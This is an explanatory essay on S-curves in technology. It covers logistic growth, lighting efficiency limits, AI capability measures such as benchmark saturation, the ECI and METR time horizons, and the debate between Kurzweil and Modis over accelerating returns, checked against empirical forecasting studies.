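# S-curves in AI and nanotechnology: why techniques level off and whether new ones keep progress accelerating

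## What an S-curve is and why a technique levels off

An S-curve is a line on a graph that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. Engineers, economists and historians use it to describe how a technique improves over its life. A technique is one way of doing a job, such as the propeller or the filament lamp, and a capability is the job itself, such as driving an aircraft or lighting a room. When a technique levels off, the capability can keep improving if another technique with a higher limit takes over. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil built on this to argue that technology as a whole keeps accelerating, and people have since applied the idea to computer chips, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. To judge that argument, we first need to know why a single technique slows down, because the cause determines what could end the slowdown.

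### The logistic curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst developed it in three papers between 1838 and 1847 to describe a population that grows towards the largest number its surroundings can support. The formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where y is the level at time t. K is the ceiling, the level that y approaches and never passes. The rate r sets how fast the early growth runs, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, the moment at which the curve stops getting steeper. The letter e stands for the constant 2.718.

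At t = t₀ the exponent is zero, so the power of e equals 1 and y is half of K. Long before t₀, the power of e is so large that the 1 added to it is negligible, and y grows almost exponentially at rate r. Long after t₀, the power of e approaches zero and y is just under K.

Calculus gives the speed of the rise, r × y × (1 − y/K). Dividing by y turns this into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

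The part in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. At the inflection point half is unused, so the growth rate has fallen to half of r. For example, a technique might have a ceiling of 100, an r of 50% a year and an inflection point in year 10. The last two columns give the rates at that moment.

| Year | Level | Points gained per year | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 49.7% |
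| 4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 47.6% |
| 8 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 36.6% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0% |
| 12 | 73.1 | 9.8 | 13.4% |
| 16 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.3% |

In year 10 the technique is gaining points faster than at any other time, but its percentage growth has halved. Two observers with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether it is booming or fading. Percentage growth, shown in the last column, falls from the first row onwards. If acceleration means a rise in the percentage growth rate, a logistic curve never accelerates, even in the early stretch where it bends upwards. So if the best performance available from any technique does accelerate, the cause must be something other than one technique following its logistic curve.

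The early rows show little sign of the ceiling. The growth rate falls by about two percentage points between years 0 and 4, a change that ordinary measurement error would hide, so it is hard to estimate a ceiling from early data. Also, not every S-curve is symmetric like the logistic. The Gompertz curve, which the London actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised to describe human mortality, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling and then approaches it much more slowly. Someone who assumed a logistic and doubled the level at the steepest point would therefore underestimate the ceiling.

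### Adoption, time and effort

Much confusion about S-curves arises because people plot different things on the axes. In marketing, the curve usually shows how many customers have adopted a product. Nicholls (1986), in *The “S-Curve”*, used it to help estimate how a market will develop and to time a firm's capital, hiring and pricing decisions. An adoption curve has an obvious ceiling, since a country has only so many households, but it shows little about how good the product is. Households can keep buying a lamp for decades after its efficiency stops improving, and telephones can keep getting better after everybody owns one.

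A graph of performance against time comes closer to what most people mean by technological progress, but it mixes the properties of the technique with the amount of work people put into it. In the same year as Nicholls, the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster published *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, which plots performance against cumulative research effort, measured in money or engineers' time. Foster's curve starts flat because early effort goes into learning the basics. It steepens once that knowledge starts to produce results, and flattens again as the technique nears its limit. Foster based his advice to companies on this final flattening, where an established firm tends to keep spending while an attacker works on a newer technique whose curve is still steep.

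A technique's progress can look different when plotted against time than when plotted against effort. Suppose every doubling of a firm's total research spending adds ten points of performance. If the total doubles every two years, performance rises by a steady five points a year, and a graph against time shows no slowdown even though each point costs more than the last. If the firm then freezes its annual budget, each further ten points takes twice as long as the ten before, and the graph against time flattens sharply, although the technique hasn't changed. A plateau over time may therefore reflect spending that has stopped growing, while steady progress may depend on spending more every year.

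### Why techniques level off

Some techniques run into a physical limit. A steam turbine converts heat into motion as the heat flows from hot steam to cooling water. Thermodynamics caps the share it can convert at one minus the ratio of the colder absolute temperature to the hotter one. With steam at 550 °C and cooling water at 30 °C, the cap is about 63%. Better blades and bearings can bring a turbine closer to that cap but not past it. Hotter steam would raise the cap, but only up to the temperature the turbine's metal can withstand.

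Other techniques level off because they use up an input. A country that builds hydroelectric dams eventually runs out of good river sites, and its hydropower stops growing even though each turbine works as well as before. The logistic formula describes this cause most literally, because Verhulst derived it for populations whose growth slowed in proportion to how much of their surroundings they had already filled. For most technologies there is no such derivation, and the logistic is used because its shape is convenient.

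A third cause is that people find the easiest improvements first. If an engineer tries designs at random and keeps the best, the second design has a one in two chance of beating everything before it, the tenth a one in ten chance, and the thousandth a one in a thousand chance. Improvements never stop, but the wait between them keeps growing. Aircraft factories showed a similar, regular pattern. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the learning curve*, reported that the fourth plane of a series took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. If the first plane takes 100 units of labour, the second takes 80 and the 64th about 26. The first saving of 20 units took one extra plane, but after the 64th it takes another 64 planes to save about 5 more. Hirschmann noted that on ordinary axes the line drops quickly and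 then trails off. Yet the rule sets no limit, since each doubling of the number of planes built still cuts the labour per plane by 20%, so a curve can look flat for years without being near a limit.

The remaining cause is a limit in some other part of the system. Suppose a computer program spends 90% of its running time on arithmetic and 10% on reading data from a disk. A processor that does arithmetic ten times faster makes the whole program about 5.3 times faster. A processor a hundred times faster makes it about 9.2 times faster, and an infinitely fast one makes it 10 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The program's speed levels off even if processors keep improving, so someone who measured only the program would wrongly conclude that processors had stopped improving.

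The remedy depends on the cause. If a technique has reached a physical limit, only a technique that escapes the limit will help. If inputs are short, a substitute or more economical use may help. If the easy improvements are gone, more effort still brings progress, but each gain takes more effort than the last. The program needs only a faster disk, not a successor to the processor. In practice the causes overlap, and a flat curve alone isn't enough to tell which of them are at work.

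### Electric lighting

Lighting is a good example of one technique reaching a limit and being replaced by another that has its own limit, because physicists can calculate both limits. They measure useful light in lumens, which weight radiation by the sensitivity of the human eye. One watt of pure green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive, is 683 lumens. One watt of red light from a helium-neon laser is 160 lumens, and one watt of infrared is zero. Lamps are compared by how many lumens they give per watt of electricity.

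Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, treats the lamp's efficiency as the product of two factors. One is the fraction of the electricity that the lamp turns into radiation of any kind. The other is the number of lumens in each watt of that radiation, which depends only on its mix of wavelengths.

A filament lamp turns nearly all its electricity into radiation, but little of that radiation is visible. At 2,800 kelvin, a typical filament temperature, an ideal glowing body emits only 6% of its radiation as visible light and produces 15 lumens per watt. (Real tungsten reaches the same 15 at around 2,500 kelvin, because a slightly larger share of its radiation is visible.) Heating the filament further would help, since a hotter body emits more of its radiation at shorter wavelengths. At 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface, 37% of the radiation is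 visible and the figure rises to 93 lumens per watt. But tungsten melts at about 3,700 kelvin. A material that stayed solid at higher temperatures would raise the limit, but only to 96 lumens per watt, where Murphy's curve for an ideal glowing body peaks at 6,640 kelvin. Above that temperature the figure falls, because more of the output is ultraviolet.

Fluorescent tubes and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) avoid both, because they do not rely on a hot body's glow. In a fluorescent tube, an electric current makes mercury vapour emit ultraviolet radiation, which a coating on the glass converts into visible light. In a typical white LED, a semiconductor emits blue light, and a coating converts part of it into longer wavelengths that mix with the remaining blue to look white. Almost none of the radiation is infrared. When Murphy measured lamps of the time, a compact fluorescent lamp gave 349 lumens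 per watt of radiation, some 23 times the filament's figure. But it converted only about 16% of its electricity into light, far less than the filament converted into radiation, so it gave 56 lumens per watt of electricity. A small warm-white LED performed almost the same, giving 341 lumens per watt of light and converting about 17% of its electricity.

Fluorescent lamps and LEDs overtook the filament because most of the radiation they emit is visible light, while most of a filament's is infrared. They were much worse than the filament at converting electricity into radiation, so they had a lot of room to improve. A lamp that converts 16 or 17% of its electricity could in principle become about six times more efficient without any change in the colour of its light, and LED lamps have since passed 100 lumens per watt.

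Lamp efficiency has a limit, though. Even a lamp that turned all its electricity into visible light would have to spread that light across the spectrum to look white, and every wavelength other than green produces fewer lumens per watt. Murphy calculates that sunlight limited to 400 to 700 nanometres gives 251 lumens per watt. A separate calculation in *Light production metrics of radiation sources* (2013) gives about 250 for the same case. For a perfectly even spectrum, that paper gives 179 between 380 and 780 nanometres, while Murphy gives 253 between 406 and 697. Almost all of this difference arises because the wider band includes light at its edges that the eye barely detects.

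Trimming the edges of the spectrum further, to keep only the wavelengths at which the eye has at least 5% of its peak sensitivity, raises the figure to 348 lumens per watt for a sunlike spectrum, but the light no longer counts as white and renders colours badly. Murphy puts the ceiling for acceptable white light at 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how warm the light must be and how accurately it must render colours. Mixing a few pure colours can in theory do slightly better. Murphy cites a four-wavelength design that reaches 408 lumens per watt, but adds that the light becomes unacceptable if the strengths of the separate colours vary by about 10%.

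That ceiling is roughly 17 to 25 times the filament's 15 lumens per watt, and it also applies to fluorescent tubes, LEDs and anything invented later. A whole series of techniques can therefore have a ceiling, which in this case is set by the job of producing white light for human eyes from each watt. Beyond that limit, saving more energy requires changing the job, for instance by lighting just the desk or switching the lamp off in an empty room. Whether a capability has a ceiling depends on how one defines and measures it, so the question is harder to answer for a capability as loosely defined as intelligence.

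### Measuring AI capability

Researchers mostly measure AI models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score between 0 and 100%. A score of that kind has to flatten eventually, whatever the models do, because nobody can answer more than all of the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a formula. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and supposed that

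score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is the steepness of the benchmark, which is high when its questions are all about equally hard. This is the logistic curve again, with capability in the place of time. Set a to 1 and let a model's capability rise in equal steps of 3, beginning 3 below the difficulty of the test. The scores run 5%, 50%, 95%, 99.8%. The third step forward is as large as the first two and moves the score by less than five points. Anyone who plotted the scores against time would see a textbook S-curve and might announce that the technique had run out, when the bend came entirely from the test.

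The flat stretch at the bottom misleads in the same way. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A test designer can widen the useful range only by making the test less precise at each level. The LessWrong essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish finely between models near that level but fail elsewhere, while a thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with only a few questions at each level.

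*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how common benchmark saturation is. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the test allows. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 95% by about 1.5 points either way, so a model at 96% may be no better than one at 94%. The researchers compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older ones tended to be more saturated, though age alone was only weakly related to saturation.

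Akhtar and colleagues separate saturation from what they call stagnation, in which the top models bunch together well below the maximum score. Stagnation is the more useful sign that a technique may have levelled off, because higher scores are still possible and the models are not reaching them. Their index cannot reliably tell the two apart, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum, so some of the 29 benchmarks it counts as saturated may be stagnant instead. Even real stagnation may be due to faulty questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models kept failing on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, used checks that rejected correct repairs. Models may also stagnate because they lack a technique that later ones have, and the paper notes that scores on some benchmarks have started rising again after such changes.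 A stagnant test with sound questions is therefore some evidence that the techniques then in use have levelled off, while a saturated test is no evidence of this.

To follow progress over longer periods, researchers need a measure with no maximum score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI computes it with the method of Ho and colleagues. If some models have taken both an old, easy test and a newer, harder one, their scores show how much harder the newer test is, and a chain of such comparisons places models from different years on one scale. The original study fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On that scale, the capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line while individual tests saturated one after another. *Interpreting ECI*, Epoch AI's guide to the index, puts the time a test takes to saturate at one to three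 years.

The index has no maximum, and its scores only have meaning relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, a percentage growth rate would be meaningless, but one can look for a change in slope. Developers can raise a model's index score by tuning it to well-known tests, a single number hides whether a model is better at programming or mathematics, and the difficulty of the newest tests is uncertain as long as every model scores near zero on them. If nobody wrote harder tests, the ECI would in effect saturate too.

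The other open-ended measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The evaluators pay professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They run each model on the same tasks several times, fit a logistic curve to its chance of success as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to human working time, and models usually finish much faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always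 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks have clearer instructions than most paid work and are scored automatically, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's office work.

Hours have a true zero, so a time horizon can meaningfully grow by some percentage a year. The two measures agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line on their capability scale corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and their fit accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A steeper slope on the ECI would then mean that the time horizon is accelerating in the strict sense, with a higher percentage growth rate. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same small community builds the tests behind both measures and prefers tasks a computer can mark.

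The time horizon has no upper limit, because tasks can be any length, but any given set of tasks has a longest one. METR ran into this problem in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the tasks were still hard for the model. Small statistical choices also began to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s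 time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and also becoming harder to measure.

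## How a series of S-curves could keep growth going

A series of techniques can exceed the limit of any one of them, as when LEDs improved lighting beyond the limit of the filament lamp. Ray Kurzweil made the stronger claim that successors keep arriving, at shorter and shorter intervals, so that the overall curve (the best performance available at each date from any technique) accelerates. Simple arithmetic shows what the successors would have to be like for him to be right.

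### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil recalls in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he spent the 1990s gathering data on information technologies, which seemed to be improving faster and faster, and developed a theory to explain it. He called it the law of accelerating returns and presented it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out its parts as a list. He calls a technique a "paradigm". In plainer terms, the argument has four premises:

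1. Each technique improves exponentially for a time, then levels off as it exhausts its potential.
2. As its limits become apparent, the pressure to find a replacement grows.
3. A successor takes over, and exponential growth continues.
4. The gains feed back into the search for the next technique, because better tools speed up the design of better tools and because success attracts more money.

The second premise comes from *One Half an Argument* (2001), an exchange on the website Edge in which Kurzweil says that changes of technique turn a "cascade" of S-curves into one continuing exponential.

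Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy from 49 machines built over the twentieth century. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) counts five generations of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that the doubling time for computing power per dollar fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001, which means the growth rate itself rose.

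Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their own limit by 2019. In remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said at least twenty techniques could replace them, though nobody could be sure which would. His favourite was circuits built in three dimensions from nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. The 2001 essay also names three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

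The dates in this example don't fit the theory well. Kurzweil puts the transistor at around 1947 and the integrated circuit at around 1958, yet the integrated circuit was still the leading technique in 2001. Growth was fastest during those four decades without a new generation, so a quicker succession of generations can't explain the acceleration. The integrated circuit also can't be one technique on one logistic curve, because percentage growth on such a curve only falls. Kurzweil gives part of the explanation when he mentions other improvements that designers kept adding, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last. Each of his generations combines many smaller techniques, and the count of five depends on how one groups them.

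In the essay's small mathematical model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially, by a constant percentage a year. To make that percentage rise, Kurzweil adds exponentially growing spending on computing, and the percentage growth rate is then proportional to spending. (The solution he prints mistakenly makes the growth rate rise by a fixed amount each year, whereas his equations make it rise by a fixed percentage.) The doubling time on the curve he fits to the century's data falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and would reach about four months by 2100.

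In this model, the acceleration comes from rising spending. The model doesn't include techniques levelling off or new ones replacing them. It assumes that knowledge will keep turning into computing power at the same rate, which the first three premises were supposed to establish.

### The arithmetic of successive curves

The technique in the earlier logistic example had a ceiling of 100, an initial growth rate of 50% a year and an inflection point in year 10. Suppose that a successor with a ceiling of 1,000 follows the same curve ten years later, another with a ceiling of 10,000 follows ten years after that, and so on. Between years 10 and 20 the numbers look like this:

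| Year | First technique | Successor | Best available | Growth rate of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 50.0 | 25% |
| 12 | 73.1 | 18.0 | 73.1 | 13% |
| 14 | 88.1 | 47.4 | 88.1 | 6% |
| 16 | 95.3 | 119 | 119 | 44% |
| 18 | 98.2 | 269 | 269 | 37% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 500 | 500 | 25% |

The successor overtakes the first technique around year 15.5, and growth in the best available level jumps from 3% to 45% a year. Over the whole ten years the level rises tenfold, from 50 to 500, and over the next ten it rises tenfold again, an average of 23% a year, compounded continuously. The overall curve is therefore roughly exponential, with a slow stretch before each takeover. Progress would seem to plateau to someone with data only for years 10 to 15, and to accelerate sharply to someone with data only for years 14 to 18, although the long-run rate never changed.

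That long-run rate depends on two numbers, the factor m by which each successor raises the ceiling and the gap d in years between one inflection point and the next:

average growth rate = ln(m) / d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With m = 10 and d = 10, the formula gives the 23%. Growth accelerates only if this fraction gets larger from one gap to the next. The table below shows five possible series.

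| Gaps in years | Factor by which the ceiling rises | Average growth per year in each gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 23%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 23%, 29%, 36%, 45% |
| 10, 12.5, 15.6, 19.5 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 23%, 18%, 15%, 12% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 | 23%, 12%, 6%, 3% |
| 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 10, 6.3, 4.4, 3.3 | 23%, 23%, 23%, 23% |

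In the second row, each gap is 0.8 times the one before, and growth accelerates without limit, because infinitely many successions would fit into 50 years (10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 50). Ten successions take 44.6 years and twenty take 49.4. After twenty, the ceiling has risen by a factor of 10²⁰ and the next successor is due in six weeks. No real series of inventions could keep this up, so the gaps would have to stop shrinking before year 50.

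In Kurzweil's own, milder version, the time between changes of technique halves every decade. After a ten-year gap, the next gap is about half as long, but after a one-year gap, the next is only about 7% shorter. Growth becomes enormous, but Kurzweil says its rate stays mathematically finite.

Shorter gaps between techniques also require techniques that improve faster. The best available level at any time is the level of one technique, so it can't grow faster than that technique does. If every technique starts out improving by 50% a year, the overall curve can't grow faster than 50% a year, however quickly inventors come up with new ones, unless a successor is already ahead when it first appears.

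In the fourth row, successors keep arriving on schedule forever, but total progress stays finite. Each one multiplies the ceiling by the square root of the previous factor, and the product 10 × 3.2 × 1.8 × 1.3 × … never exceeds 100. In the last row, the gaps shrink as they do in the second, but the improvements shrink with them and growth stays at 23%. So successors arriving more and more often don't by themselves mean that growth is accelerating. Growth accelerates in only one of the five rows, although every row has an unbroken succession of better techniques.

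### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the forecasting firm Growth Dynamics, agrees that techniques replace one another but thinks the whole series has a ceiling. In his review *The Singularity Myth*, he faulted Kurzweil's 2005 book for loose definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) gave what he considers the most fundamental argument, that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve.

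*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) estimates how much growth remains. A logistic curve differs by 15% from the exponential it initially resembles once it reaches 13% of its ceiling. Modis thinks most people would notice a difference of that size, and at that point the ceiling is about seven times the current level. He adds that a process below about 10% of its potential can't have a serious impact on society. In his three examples (American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip), growth began to look explosive at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. On that basis, a technology that already seems explosive would grow to at most fourteen times its current level.

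This estimate is weak. If a trend shows no departure from an exponential, its ceiling is at least seven times the current level, and the data don't rule out one a million times higher. The upper bound comes entirely from the claim about impact, which the history of computing contradicts. Kurzweil points out that the price-performance of computers has improved several billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s, when computers already handled airline reservations and guided spacecraft.

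Modis has a better argument about the series as a whole. He describes growth as a set of small S-curves inside a large one, the envelope. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves together formed a larger S-curve. According to his calculations, the small curves are longest in the middle of the envelope and shorter towards both ends. Once 87% of the potential is used up, they last 0.3 times as long as they did at the midpoint. On this view, a worker who noticed that a computer maker's product names were changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology was 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes shortening intervals as evidence of acceleration, while Modis thinks they can be a sign of exhaustion. The arithmetic above allows both, and measuring how much each successor adds would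 distinguish them.

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil writes that he had made the same point about S-curves in five sections of his book. He considers most of Modis's examples, such as economic output, car accidents and population, irrelevant because the law concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. In 2001, however, he had written that it applies to all of technology. He also rejects the number of transistors on a chip as a measure because it tracks a single technique, whereas calculations per second per dollar carries over from one technique to the next and had shown no slowdown. On the envelope, he concedes that physics limits computation but calculates that "trillions fold" improvement remains.

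Modis and Kurzweil both accept that there is a final ceiling but disagree about how far away it is. If each new technique raises the ceiling tenfold, Modis's estimate leaves room for about one more and Kurzweil's for at least twelve. Even Kurzweil's trillionfold improvement is only 40 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling a year. That is hard to reconcile with his 2001 statement that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century.

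### Counting milestones

Kurzweil bases his wider claim, that technological change in general is accelerating, on lists of historical turning points. He notes that life's first steps took billions of years, that a change of technique took a century or two around the year 1000, and that by 2001 it took only a few years. He built a central chart in his 2005 book from data that Modis had collected for Modis's own research, so the two men were arguing over the same list.

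In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) describes how he had earlier combined thirteen sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. To turn dates into a measure of change, he defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which makes the change each introduced inversely proportional to the gap after it. A gap half as long counts as twice the change. Any acceleration in the resulting curve therefore only reflects milestones being closer together in time, and their dates depend on who drew up the lists.

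Modis acknowledges the limitations of his data. Only one of the timelines, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, covered the whole period with dates. Modis added the dates to another himself, a third consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic-type curve to the 28 milestones, and the logistic fitted only slightly better. On the exponential, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with each gap about 0.47 times the last. As in the 0.8 example, the shrinking gaps add up to a finite time, so the series would end soon after 2022. On the logistic, the next milestone would come in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis later reported, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 article, that none of the exponential's early milestones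 had appeared.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. After refitting the logistic curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, he expects the next in 2050–2052 and less change per milestone from then on. The logistic was wrong by ten years, but it did better than the exponential, which predicted a rush of milestones that Modis never saw. However, Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. Someone who believes in acceleration could add the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and deep learning, and the exponential would then fit much better. The new forecast also depends largely on just six milestones, those since the Renaissance.

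Memory may distort the lists as well. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012, after someone told him that he should have included Facebook. People know more about recent events and forget older ones, and that alone could make milestones seem to cluster towards the present. In 2025 he answered that the most important events are remembered, and that few can have been forgotten since the Renaissance. His own list suggests otherwise. He merges the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method into one milestone, although they are spread over well over a century, but counts the internet and AI separately, although he dates them 28 years apart. Someone making a list in 1650 might have counted the first three separately and so concluded that history was speeding up towards 1650.

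Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute is more about the choice of model than about historical facts. A logistic curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use a product. They argue that a logistic curve applied to the whole of history "assumes what it tries to explain", because its shape already contains the levelling off that Modis presents as a finding. They think the exponential deserves the same scrutiny. Kurzweil's equations support this view, since they produce continued growth only because they include nothing that could stop it.

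Fisher and Severini replace the single curve with a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, continues steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates only if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks and make later innovations easier. They doubt that anyone can determine scientifically which will happen. That seems right for technology as a whole, which has no agreed unit of progress. But it is too pessimistic for a single well-defined capability, because one can date each successive technique and measure how much it improved performance.

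### What could bring a successor in time

Kurzweil's second premise relies on users wanting a replacement as a technique slows down, and paying for the search. But to avoid a delay, somebody has to pay for the successor earlier, while it is still inferior and the leading technique is doing well. In the example above, the successor overtook the first technique between years 15 and 16 only because it already existed in year 10, when it was about a seventh as good. If its developers had waited until the first technique was visibly flat, in year 16, and started from the same low level, it would have taken over in about year 22. If that six-year delay happened every time, the gap between successive techniques would grow from ten years to sixteen, and average growth would fall from 23% to 14%.

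Demand can also run out. Modis thinks computing power will fall far short of Kurzweil's forecasts, mostly because people will stop wanting more of it, just as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators.

Rivalry can help with the timing, because a firm or country that fears losing the lead has a reason to back a successor technique early. Fisher and Severini see this happening in AI. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini add that if such machines do become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed they were. Belief in the law could therefore help make it come true by increasing effort, but effort can't guarantee that a better technique exists.

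Growth depends less on any one technique when there are many candidates. If each of twenty techniques has an independent 10% chance of being ready within a decade, the probability that at least one is ready is 88%. With five techniques, it is 41%. But candidates for the same job often share an obstacle. If all twenty needed the same missing manufacturing method, they would succeed or fail together, and the probability could fall to about 10%. Kurzweil's twenty candidates are therefore reassuring only to the extent that they face different obstacles.

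Demand, rivalry and parallel research all affect when a successor arrives, but they don't explain why its ceiling should be much higher. The arithmetic depends just as heavily on the ceiling as on the timing. Feedback from better tools doesn't explain a higher ceiling either, since a faster computer may help engineers find the next technique sooner without changing what physics allows it to do. Kurzweil's premises give no reason to expect tenfold increases in the ceiling rather than shrinking ones like those in the fourth row. His evidence that the increases have been large enough comes mainly from computing, where successors did arrive, so it can't show how often they fail to.

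## What the historical record shows about successors

Several groups of researchers have tested parts of Kurzweil's argument on far more technologies than his five generations of computing hardware. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tracked 14 technologies in four markets. Performance tended to stand still for years and then jump, and rival techniques could overtake each other several times or not at all. These findings contradicted the standard picture, in which a technique follows one S-curve and its successor starts below it, passes it once and stays ahead.

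A technology can level off before it reaches its limit, as gas-discharge lamps did. They stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, but Sood and Tellis report that a large improvement after almost 20 years put them back ahead.

### Smooth curves or irregular steps

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They then withheld the last five years of data and compared how well different models forecast them. In their own model, Step And Wait, they assumed that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, and they estimated the waits and jumps from the technology's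 past and from the other technologies.

| Model | Median error (natural logarithm) | Forecast typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

A forecast of no improvement was more accurate than both S-curves and far more accurate than the exponential, because many techniques go more than five years without a jump. By the model's estimates, filament lamps went almost 20 years on average between jumps of about 12%, and LEDs went 3.6 years between jumps of about 40%. Adding information such as the number of competing techniques reduced the error of Step And Wait to 0.13.

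This is good evidence that progress in products is irregular, but weaker evidence against S-curves. A product's performance stays fixed until the next model comes out, even if the laboratory behind it is making steady progress. Five years is also too short to test for a ceiling. A technique could follow a logistic curve over half a century and still improve in steps within any five-year period.

The study also found that newer technologies improve faster, which seems to support Kurzweil, but the newer technologies in the sample are mostly electronic, and the pattern does not hold in every market. LEDs improved faster than filament lamps, at 9% a year against 1%. In computer memory, however, magnetic storage, which dates from 1937, improved by 28% a year, while the four later techniques improved by 12 to 20%. Flow batteries, introduced in 1980, improved more slowly than fuel cells, which date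 from 1838.

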